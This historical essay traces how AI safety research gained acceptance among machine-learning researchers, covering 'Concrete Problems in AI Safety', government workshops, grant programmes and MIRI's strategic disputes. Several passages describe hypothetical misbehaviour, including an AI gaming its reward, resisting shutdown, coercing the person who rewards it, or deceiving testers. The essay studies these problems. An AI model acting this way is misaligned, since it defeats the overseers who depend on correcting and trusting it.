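Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before moving to Google. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but did not think they described anything a researcher could act on. He also told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that his own field was "a little bit confused". Many ML researchers took AI safety to mean the fear that machines would turn on their creators out of malice. Those who knew better still worried that discussing safety would feed that fear.

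In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) offered an alternative. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. The acknowledgements include leading ML researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Dean, as well as people from the AI risk circle, including Holden Karnofsky. A grant from the Future of Life Institute's research programme paid for part of Christiano's work.

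"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. Such accidents do not require malice, consciousness or superintelligence. The paper described five problems and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out something people care about | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
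| Reward hacking | The system can score well by cheating | Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot closes its eyes |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check every decision | The robot must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking each time |
| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error does damage | The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike those it trained on | The robot uses harsh factory chemicals in an office |

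The vase is a small version of Bostrom's paperclip factory, since the robot ignores whatever its objective leaves out. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might break. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising change in general:

score = reward for the task − λ × change to the surroundings

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty for change. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving a box, and loses 1 point for time if it goes through the vase or 2 if it goes around. Without the penalty for change, it scores 9 by breaking the vase and 8 by sparing it. If it also loses 3 points for each object it disturbs other than the box, breaking the vase scores only 6, so the robot goes around.

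"Change" is hard to define. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it loses 3 points whenever a colleague moves a chair, which gives it a reason to stop the colleague. It could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when the robot is holding something heavy. Amodei and colleagues proposed a first experiment in which a simulated agent moves a block past many vases, arranged differently each time, to see whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. A student could do this with standard tools and write it up as an ordinary ML paper, without having any opinion about superintelligence.

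"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" barely discusses catastrophe. Its introduction mentions the risk from superintelligent agents as one of the "extreme scenarios" that had dominated public discussion. Amodei and colleagues, citing Ernest Davis's review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, thought that such scenarios tended to produce imprecise speculation and that researchers could discuss accidents productively without them. In the conclusion they wrote only that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge". Some of the older argument remains, however. They warned that an agent whose reward depends on a person may have an incentive to "coerce or harm" that person, and they mentioned in a parenthesis the problem of agents that block their own shutdown. Readers of Bostrom's book would have recognised both points, which others could easily have missed.

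In an interview with the Future of Life Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei said that the response to the paper had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. He said that even Etzioni had praised it, telling a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had objected mostly to the vagueness of earlier warnings, which gave them nothing to work on. Amodei was judging the reception of his own paper, but there is other evidence that the approach worked. Google's experimental laboratory, X, told the White House in 2016 that the paper had identified the right technical challenges, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper".

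### What Amodei said about the long term

Although the paper did not mention extinction, Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was likely, and considered it quite possible that safety would be manageable. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth doing even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue.

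Amodei's main claim was that weak and powerful systems can fail in the same ways. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, partly because too few of them appeared in its training pictures, and it gave no sign that it was unsure. An AGI trained in a simulation and then released into the real world might make the same kind of mistake, with far worse results. Amodei wanted research to follow "a thread running from long term to short term things", and he wanted researchers to update their methods as systems became more powerful. He admitted that some dangers would probably be specific to powerful systems, but he doubted that anyone could identify them yet.

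His scientific reason for starting with weak systems was that researchers can test ideas on them and find out when they are wrong. He was also aware of how the subject sounded. Axios (2017) quoted his remark to *Wired* that studying the mundane failures of current systems "seems less scary and a lot saner" than warning about a problem that might be 50 years away. But he sometimes addressed the larger subject in public. In October 2017 he and Sutskever wrote an article for *The Wall Street Journal* headlined *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat*, though newspapers usually write their own headlines.

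### The White House workshops

In 2016 President Obama's science office co-hosted four public workshops on AI, in Seattle, Washington, Pittsburgh and New York, according to the schedule published by Inside Privacy (2016). Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, who watched all four, recalled that researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term problems and "definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence". But when they described their own research, they kept raising problems of control, transparency and bias that would also matter for advanced AI.

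Etzioni opened the first workshop by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later. But when an audience member questioned him, he said that people would see "more unexpected behavior" as software grew more complex (Conn, 2016, *The White House Considers the Future of AI*).

The Pittsburgh meeting in June was about safety and control, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists Amodei, Horvitz and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. According to one attendee's notes, Horvitz called superintelligence the elephant in the room, and the audience was amused. Several speakers feared that an accident would frighten the public and cut off research money, which gave them reason to favour safety but avoid alarming talk. The attendee, who was worried about AI risk, had expected opinion to be more divided and was surprised that almost nobody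 took loss of control seriously. He also thought the Google paper resembled much of MIRI's work in different language, and that mainstream researchers had received it far better.

Written submissions made the same distinction between safety and superintelligence, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of them. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" and complained about commentators from other fields. In the same submission, it asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, blamed "celebrity non-experts" for the public's fears and warned that exaggerated hopes could cause a backlash against research.

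In October the White House's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's safety and security problems, and fund some research on longer-term ones. This is Amodei's approach applied to government, and it has the same weakness, which is that fixing today's faults will not be enough preparation if advanced AI is dangerous in ways that current systems are not, for example by deceiving the people who test it.

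### Workshops and company teams

Safety researchers also needed somewhere to publish. Two days after *Concrete Problems* appeared online, Steinhardt and others held a workshop at ICML in New York. Steinhardt (2016) had circulated a call for papers, *CfP*, asking how anyone can be confident that a system that has performed well will continue to. The group held a second workshop at NIPS that December, with 29 papers. CSER, which co-sponsored it, says these workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue".

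The organisers gave NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* a cautious title. In their abstract, they wrote of strengthening "reliability engineering" and gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples, without mentioning human-level AI. But the programme went further, as Krakovna (2016) reported in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*. One paper examined whether an agent that is still learning its reward would try to manipulate the learning process. In a poster, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell asked whether robots should have off switches.

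A year later the subject was easier to name. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, David Krueger and two others called their 2017 workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, and Krakovna described it as a version of the earlier workshops with more focus on the long term. Pieter Abbeel, a leading robotics researcher at Berkeley, gave a keynote at the same conference, the field's largest. He ended by asking an audience of thousands of researchers how people could align the values of AI systems with their own, because "at some point, they might be smarter than us".

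Companies provided safety jobs, though only a few at first. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but that many doubted anyone could work on it yet. He and Christiano hoped to persuade them by example.

Their main example was a joint paper with researchers at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, on learning from human preferences. In their method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to do what the network predicts the person will prefer. Daniel Ziegler, an OpenAI engineer, says in the interview *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that a few hundred comparisons were enough to teach a simulated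 leg to do a backflip. Writing an explicit formula for a good backflip is much harder.

In late 2017, DeepMind published its own safety tests, which covered switching an agent off, avoiding side effects and coping with conditions that differed from training (Fortune, 2017). For students who feared that safety work would end their careers, papers from two of the field's most admired laboratories were probably more reassuring than any open letter.

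The field's growth in these years is hard to measure because any count depends on what qualifies as safety research. In the same interview as Ziegler, Catherine Olsson of Google Brain said that AI safety was "definitely not one field". She thought of it as a community of people who liked to use the phrase for very different kinds of work, from decision theory to experiments on image classifiers. A count of all reliability research would be many times larger than one limited to loss of control, and citations of *Concrete Problems* do not show which of the two a researcher cared about.

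### The price of respectability

Under this strategy, researchers might not learn why anyone thought the work was urgent, and they might favor problems that were easy to publish over those that mattered most for preventing a catastrophe.

Some evidence supports the first. Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately left extinction out of their 2021 list of safety problems, as an earlier section described. Most of the ML researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had heard of AI safety, but most had not considered AI's long-term future. One would expect this if the term had spread faster than the argument behind it, though some of them may have heard the argument and forgotten it.

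The evidence for the second drawback is more indirect. Krakovna noted that most of the papers she picked out at NIPS in 2016 used one established method, inverse reinforcement learning, and she hoped for more variety. The organisers of a later workshop, described by the Future of Life Institute, included fairness and privacy in their outline of safety research, partly to bring near-term and long-term researchers together. This made the community larger, but it also let people work on "safety" without studying anything related to loss of control.

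The value of this exchange depends on how useful the easier work was. Suppose ten researchers study how to stop a system from resisting shutdown, and each contributes 3 units a year towards preventing a catastrophe, or 30 in total. Respectability then attracts 100 more people, but all 110 work on a more publishable topic, where each contributes *r* units a year. The change is an improvement if 110 × *r* is more than 30, so *r* has to be more than about 0.27, or one-eleventh of the original value. That is a small fraction, but research on unrelated faults might not reach it. The actual shift was also less complete, since some researchers went on studying shutdown.

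Amodei told Jeff Kaufman, who summarised their talk in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that safety research should be valuable as ordinary ML even to someone who did not care about the long term, because that kept it tied to results. Kaufman asked why companies wouldn't do such useful work anyway. Amodei replied that it was more useful in the long run than in the short run, so companies would do too little of it.

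He also admitted to Wiblin that the research might turn out to be "mostly just ML work", with no bearing on the systems people eventually built. He said he would not mind, because that would mean nobody could have worked on safety so early. This does not quite follow, since other work might have helped even if his did not, and researchers who chose practical problems would have missed it.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, took a more direct approach, asking what existential risks AI might pose in the next century and how technical research could reduce them. Andrew Critch worked at Berkeley and Krueger was still at Montreal, so by 2020 researchers at two leading AI departments could put human survival in the title of a technical report. But they had to argue at length that the subject belonged in AI research, whereas a paper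 on reward hacking could treat it purely as a problem of robots misbehaving.

Learning from human preferences shows both the strength and the weakness of Amodei's answer. It was useful as ML, since OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions. It also made language models much easier to sell, which brought in money for building more capable ones. In 2017 Amodei had guessed that his work might speed up AI progress "a little bit", but that the effect would probably be minor.

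### Language models and the changes of mind in 2023

Safety work was therefore respectable by the late 2010s, and surveys found growing support for it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After ChatGPT's release, prominent researchers began to talk openly about extinction. Hundreds of millions of people were soon using a program that could write essays, explain jokes and produce working code. Researchers could no longer easily dismiss the danger by saying that machines were "still so stupid", as Bengio had called them in 2016.

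Bengio was the first of the two to act. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He has attributed his earlier silence both to thinking human-level AI was far off and to finding the danger painful to think about.

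On 1 May, Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. He told *The New York Times* that he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and no longer thought so. Language models had persuaded him that digital systems might learn better than brains do. The models hold far more knowledge than any person in far fewer connections, and when one copy learns something, all the others can have it at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly through language.

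Hinton also gave timing as his reason, but in 2015 he had given another. When Bostrom asked him why he continued his research if he expected governments to misuse it, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". *The New Yorker* reported the exchange at the time, so the account does not depend on his memory. Neither he nor Bengio gave fear of colleagues' ridicule as the main reason for his own silence, although Bengio has said that it silenced others. Hinton did mention his employer when he wrote on Twitter that he had left to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google".

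On 30 May Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by its release, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. This directly addressed pluralistic ignorance, because a researcher who had kept quiet for fear of being alone could now read a list of colleagues who agreed.

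A signature on this statement is much better evidence of concern about extinction than one on the January 2015 letter, because someone who thought the danger was imaginary could not honestly have signed the statement. It doesn't show how likely each signer thought extinction was, or what they wanted governments to do. Some who refused to sign had narrower objections than their refusal suggested. Blake Richards, a researcher at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, opposed making extinction a global priority because he thought it would distract politicians from existing harms. But he said he would have supported a statement that researchers needed to consider the risk. That was close to what people asking for more attention to AI risk had wanted in the 2010s.

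### Those who did not change

LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked basic abilities such as planning and understanding the physical world, and that a cat was still more intelligent in the ways that mattered.

Ng also remained unconvinced. He said in 2023 that he did not see how AI could cause human extinction, and he discussed the question publicly with Hinton. He also accused large companies of encouraging the fear to win regulations that would hurt smaller competitors and open-source software. This was a different complaint from his joke about Mars. Once the heads of the leading companies were warning about extinction, critics could no longer easily call the idea a fringe belief, so many questioned the motives of the people who held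 it. That charge is plausible for some executives, but it does not fit Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, or academics who were worried before those companies had products to sell.

### The cost of speaking in 2025 and 2026

A university researcher now risks much less by saying that AI could be dangerous. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and used the attention to repeat his warnings. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments. Its first edition, in January 2025, treated loss of control as a subject on which experts disagreed, and a student can cite it without seeming eccentric. Student interest has grown enormously, as the figures for the MATS training programme show. Some academics still distrust the AI safety movement, which Naomi Saphra compared to a religion looking for converts. A student may therefore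 lose more by seeming to belong to the movement than by studying the problem. This rests on testimony, like most of the evidence for the 2010s, and nobody seems to have measured whether working on AI safety now helps or hurts applicants for academic jobs.

The leaders of AI companies have themselves warned about extinction, so an employee is unlikely to be ridiculed for agreeing with them, but criticising the employer is riskier. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Ziegler, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of them withheld their names, which suggests that they still expected to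 be punished for speaking.

Calls to stop AI development also divide people who agree about the danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not. They may have disagreed with a ban, but any of their employees who supported one would have been publicly opposing the company's main project.

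The word "safety" has meanwhile become less welcome in some governments. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2016 researchers who wanted a hearing in Washington could talk about safety as long as they left out superintelligence, but by 2025 some who wanted to work with the American government had reason to avoid both words.

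## How much was stigma and how much was safety researchers' own choice

In the early 2010s hardly anyone trained in machine learning worked on AI safety. Stigma may explain this, if interested researchers stayed away to protect their reputations. Or the small organisations already working on AI risk may have been responsible, because they put ML researchers off, gave them no work that used their skills, or did not look for them.

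If stigma was the main barrier, ML researchers who were already interested should have come forward once the stigma eased. If safety organisations' own choices were the main barrier, we should find that they failed to recruit or use ML researchers even when some were available. Most researchers may also have had no interest in the subject, in which case less ridicule or better recruiting would have brought in few of them.

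| Evidence | Expected if stigma was the main barrier | Expected if safety groups' choices were |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for the first large grants, in 2015 | Many ML researchers apply once leading figures have endorsed the subject | Many apply once somebody offers work they recognise as research |
| Order of events, 2014 to 2018 | Newcomers follow respectability | Newcomers follow usable research problems |
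| People whom stigma could hardly hurt | They take up safety early and in large numbers | They stay away, or work separately from the safety groups |
| ML-trained people whom safety groups already knew | The groups put their skills to use | The groups reject their advice or give them other work |

### What MIRI chose, and why

MIRI shaped computer scientists' impression of AI safety more than any other group did, because it was the more technical of the two main institutes. In May 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky criticised its conduct as well as its arguments. He thought its staff believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. When outsiders disagreed, the staff seemed to him to blame the outsiders' "inferior general rationality" instead of re-examining their own case. He also thought they were too inclined to hire, and listen to,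 people who already shared their views.

Karnofsky wanted the Institute to test itself against outside standards, for example by producing a harmless invention that outsiders would find impressive. Instead, its core staff seemed to spend much of their time on rationality training and on posts for Less Wrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, and they published few papers for a group of their size. He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, equal to 22 per cent of that year's budget. The theft would hardly have mattered to ML researchers, but the shortage of papers would have, because they judged strangers by their conference papers and the Institute was asking them to read a blog instead.

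Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's new executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and agreed that its complaints were mostly either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments, he recalled phoning the Institute's advisers when he took over and hearing from most of them that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Another commenter defended the Institute, saying that many charities take years to grow from a group of enthusiasts into a professional organisation. Someone familiar with its visiting fellows programme said that fellows scored points for writing conference papers or for earning "karma", the votes that Less Wrong readers give to posts they like. The programme therefore rewarded popularity with the Institute's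 own supporters as well as academic publication.

MIRI's reasons for preferring mathematics are unusually well documented. On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Dario Amodei (then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford) and Jacob Steinhardt (a Stanford doctoral student in computer science), three critics who shared their concern about AI. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript and a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved.

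In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser expected the easiest route to human-level AI to be a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But he and Yudkowsky did not think anyone could make such a system safe once it was built. They thought engineers would have to design for safety from the start, as they do with autopilot software, and prove that the most important parts behaved correctly.

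Yudkowsky distrusted testing because a superintelligence would be in a situation that no test had covered. If 1,000 draws from a barrel produce no failures, he said, the next draw has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing, provided that it comes from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that produces smiles, which at first it can do only by making people happy. It passes 10,000 tests, then becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly and stops making people happy.

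Amodei and Steinhardt found Yudkowsky's example implausible. They thought a system that crude would fail long before it became dangerous, and Steinhardt argued that statistical methods could be very robust, whereas logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. The example has held up better than their objection. Reward hacking and distributional shift, two of the five problems in the 2016 paper they helped write, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", closely resemble it. But the paper described those problems in terms of systems that ML researchers were already building.

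MIRI's best-known problem at the time was the "Löbian obstacle", named after Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. The theorem implies that a consistent proof system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This creates a problem for an AI that will rewrite its own program only if it can prove that everything the new version proves is true. It cannot prove this about a version that uses the same axioms and rules, so each successor may have to be weaker than the last.

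Yudkowsky told the meeting that this might not be an obstacle to building AI. MIRI worked on it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to make progress on. Steinhardt had heard him say so several times and still thought that MIRI considered mathematical logic fundamental. If a sympathetic computer scientist could misunderstand this after several conversations, an ML researcher who glanced at MIRI's papers would probably misunderstand it too, and would see little connection with their own work.

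Amodei suggested describing problems in ordinary English and letting academics turn them into mathematics, which they were trained to do. Yudkowsky, who believed he had to do much of the work on a problem before anyone else could take it up, replied that this "sounds possible", but that testing it would take resources and he did not expect Amodei to be right. He had also noticed that people who proposed designs for safe AI rarely tried to break them, as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought this was only because they had not taken the problem seriously yet, as happens with any subject before it becomes a field.

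MIRI's leaders denied that they were ignoring universities. Muehlhauser said that he saw engaging academia as a large part of his daily work, and that MIRI had turned to technical research partly because academics responded to it better than to its work on strategy. Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. They disagreed with the critics mainly over which academics to approach, since MIRI was mostly attracting mathematicians and Karnofsky wanted it to spend more time with people who worked on AI. They also disagreed about openness. Muehlhauser said that knowledge of how to build a safe AI might help somebody else build an unsafe one, so MIRI had reason to be careful about what it shared.

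MIRI's distance from machine learning showed in 2013, when Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had "lost". Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around"; Hinton's team had won the image-recognition contest a year earlier. Yudkowsky explained that he had meant an older style of network, and he was willing to put learned components inside a safe AI, so the mistake matters less than it might seem. But someone who spent much time with ML researchers then would have been unlikely to make it.

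In January 2014 Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser to talk about "unacceptable software errors" in increasingly autonomous systems and to leave out claims about self-improving AI that most researchers would reject, according to MIRI's published notes of their conversation (MIRI 2014). Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people feared it would attract researchers to work that was "barely valuable at all". MIRI's workshops had given him some reason to share that fear. Participants who treated MIRI's problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something closely related but useless, while those who kept asking how an AI would use the result had contributed far more.

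The worry was reasonable, and critics later made the same complaint about respectable safety research. But it led MIRI to demand that newcomers accept its most controversial beliefs before they could be useful. Steinhardt thought the safety of autonomous systems was a very important problem, yet some of the first things he saw on MIRI's website were claims he disagreed with. He did not think decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, was relevant, so he did not know how to convince AI researchers that it was.

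Three other causes would have kept the field small even without stigma or safety researchers' own choices. MIRI and Bostrom's institute had very little money. Companies such as DeepMind could offer researchers more resources than universities could, although computing power was less of a barrier than it is now. And very few professors were willing to supervise doctoral research on safety.

### The 2015 grants

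The Future of Life Institute's grant programme was the first large test of whether AI academics would work on safety if someone paid them. Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015, days after the open letter, and said the signatures had persuaded him. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) called it the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on the subject.

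About 300 teams and individuals applied within a couple of months. That March, the organisers announced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) that they had invited roughly the best quarter to send full proposals. In July they chose 37 projects, about one in eight of the original applications, to share about $7 million. The average award was about $190,000 for up to three years. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) put the largest at $1.5 million, which would leave an average of about $150,000 for the others.

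The grant winners included some of the most respected people in AI. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Manuela Veloso, one of its past presidents; and Francesca Rossi, who headed the body that runs the field's main international conference. Dietterich's project was about learning systems that can recognize when they can't handle a new situation. Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Stuart Russell also won grants, so at least five of the 37 went to professors of AI.

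The announcements did not divide the winners by field, and some winners studied law, economics or weapons policy rather than AI. Money also went to existing safety groups, including MIRI, and to a new policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, the centre would help Bostrom expand his group.

Deep learning researchers were scarcer. Open Philanthropy thought their subject "somewhat under-represented" and noted that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the two rounds. It did not learn why, but suspected that the application took too much work for too little money. The organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. A leading deep learning group could get far more than that from a technology company, so it had reason to drop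 out even if it did not fear for its reputation.

The response is strong evidence that some people in AI were interested, although the programme's scope was broad enough that some applicants could propose work they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy also found fewer very strong first-round proposals than it had expected from the organisers' estimate.

The grants do little to separate the effects of stigma from those of safety groups' own choices, because three things changed within a few weeks. Famous researchers endorsed the subject, a donor offered millions of dollars, and a new organisation invited academics to propose their own problems instead of working on MIRI's. Any of these might have brought in the applicants. Dietterich and Russell had also told GiveWell in early 2014 that they wanted more work on safety, so they were willing to say so before the letter. If anything, their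 cases suggest that lack of money was a larger obstacle than stigma for academics who were already sympathetic.

### Which came first

The order of events after 2014 might show whether newcomers were waiting for respectability, money or something to work on.

| Year | Respectability | Money | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* receives wide attention | The two main institutes have about $1 million a year each | Very little from ML researchers |
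| 2015 | Leading researchers sign the January letter | Musk gives $10 million | About 300 grant applications; 37 projects |
| 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority | Workshops at the two main ML conferences |
| 2017 | Talks at NIPS discuss aligning AI with human values | Open Philanthropy makes a large grant to Bengio's group | OpenAI and DeepMind publish joint research |
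| 2018 | Krakovna reports that long-term safety is "slowly going mainstream" | Open Philanthropy funds its first doctoral fellows in AI | Some of the early students are moving into permanent research jobs |

Respectability and money both came in January 2015, so it is hard to tell from the first wave of applications which of the two researchers had been waiting for. Better evidence comes from May 2016, sixteen months after the letter, when Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell's offshoot, Open Philanthropy, that the culture and institutions of AI and machine learning still gave researchers little incentive to work on potential risks. He also saw little overlap between people at safety organisations and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI. Many strong academics had applied for the 2015 grants, but he thought there was room for much more technical work than anyone was doing.

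"Little incentive" is a broader complaint than stigma. A researcher who faces no ridicule for working on safety may still choose another subject that leads more reliably to papers and jobs. The January letter had made safety work more respectable without changing how conferences chose papers or departments hired.

A year later Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, was more optimistic. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said that finding common ground with AI researchers had been "easier than expected". Open Philanthropy had brought academics together and asked them to give talks on alignment, and he thought they had "quickly jumped on board" with problems close to what they already studied. He was offering grants, which gave his listeners a reason to agree with him. Still, his experience was relevant to a 2013 disagreement between MIRI and its critics.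 Karnofsky and Amodei had said it would be relatively easy to get people to do useful work on safety, while Yudkowsky had said it would be hard.

By 2017 Karnofsky and Amodei looked closer to the truth, at least about safety presented as machine learning. Researchers at the White House workshops in 2016 had still avoided talking about superintelligence, and open ridicule of the fear of extinction lasted into the 2020s, so newcomers arrived while much of the stigma remained. But they now had problems to study that did not require any belief about superintelligence, and money to study them.

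This is moderate evidence that safety groups' choices mattered more than stigma. It would be strong evidence if the same approach had worked in 2013, but nobody tried it on a large scale then. *Superintelligence* and the letter may have made researchers willing to listen, even if they were not enough to make many change subject. Yudkowsky could also reply that people took up easier problems, not the one he was worried about.

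### People with little to fear

Tenured professors could take up AI safety without risking their jobs, so if stigma was the main barrier, they should have been the first to do so, and in large numbers. Only a few of the profession's hundreds of senior members were early. Davison, McAllester and Russell had spoken up by 2014, Dietterich and Veloso took grants in 2015, and Bengio's group received one in 2017. Only Russell made AI safety the centre of his research during those years.

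Muehlhauser's conversations with AI researchers suggest why. Many told him that human-level AI was a very long way off, perhaps 300 years, but had not read anything on the question. When he asked them to consider how fast the number of researchers was growing, they said they had never thought about it. They did not want to spend time on something that would not affect their lives in the next five years. Muehlhauser was trying to recruit them, which may have colored his account, but it agrees with interviews Vael Gates conducted eight years later.

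Steinhardt defended the researchers, saying that even the best long-range forecasters had a terrible record and that a scientist would still work on the next problem whether human-level AI was 30 or 100 years away. Muehlhauser thought timing was obviously relevant to choosing what to work on. Steinhardt's approach is sensible for running a laboratory, but it can leave a whole field with no one responsible for anticipating a danger as it gets closer.

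Stigma is a harder explanation to apply to DeepMind's founders. They believed in the danger from the start, controlled their own company and had no academic careers to protect. Yet DeepMind's joint research with OpenAI and its own safety tests came out only in 2017, seven years after the company was founded. The founders may have worked on safety privately before that. They had also chosen to build AGI first. But they were not entirely free of stigma, because they needed to hire ML researchers, some of whom thought that talk of AI risk was crazy.

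On this test, the evidence counts fairly strongly against stigma as a direct barrier for senior people. It gives little support to the explanation that safety groups' own choices were responsible, because Russell and Dietterich needed no help from MIRI to find research problems, and their colleagues could have done the same. Indifference fits the evidence best, though stigma may have encouraged it.

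### The ML researchers whom safety groups knew

MIRI had access to a few people who could have helped it reach machine learning researchers. At the October 2013 meeting, Steinhardt said he was much more excited about the problem of how an AI could learn what people want than about the Löbian obstacle. He had heard a version of the problem from Paul Christiano, who was then working with MIRI on the mathematics of self-reference. In that version, an AI with unlimited computing power is supposed to pursue somebody's goals but has to find out what they are.

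Steinhardt offered to write an explanation of why this problem was worth working on. Yudkowsky did not think persuasion was the main difficulty, and said he lacked a set of sufficiently well-explained problems. He proposed designing an agent that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested building the shutdown rule into the machine that runs the agent. Yudkowsky answered that a clever agent would build itself a new machine without the rule. After a long exchange, Steinhardt concluded that the hard version depended on too many other unsolved problems to be the right place to start.

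ML researchers soon took up both problems. Three of the 37 projects that won grants in 2015 were about learning human preferences from behaviour, and by the end of 2016 Russell's students were presenting work on off switches at NIPS. Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano, none of whom worked for MIRI at the time, helped write *Concrete Problems* less than three years after the meeting. The paper took much the same approach that Amodei had recommended to Yudkowsky.

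The best evidence that safety groups' own choices mattered is MIRI's response to advice from capable people who cared about the problem. They told MIRI how to reach their colleagues, but MIRI declined to make that its main strategy. The advice worked when the people who gave it followed it themselves. Stigma cannot explain why MIRI turned it down, because MIRI already accepted the danger.

The case has limits. Of MIRI's three critics, only Steinhardt was then working in machine learning, and there is no sign that he wanted a job at MIRI. Muehlhauser was more receptive than Yudkowsky and agreed that Steinhardt's framing would appeal to most researchers. In 2016 MIRI added a second research programme, on machine learning systems, although in late 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Bostrom's institute at Oxford chose differently from MIRI and was soon doing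 experimental work on how machines could learn people's preferences.

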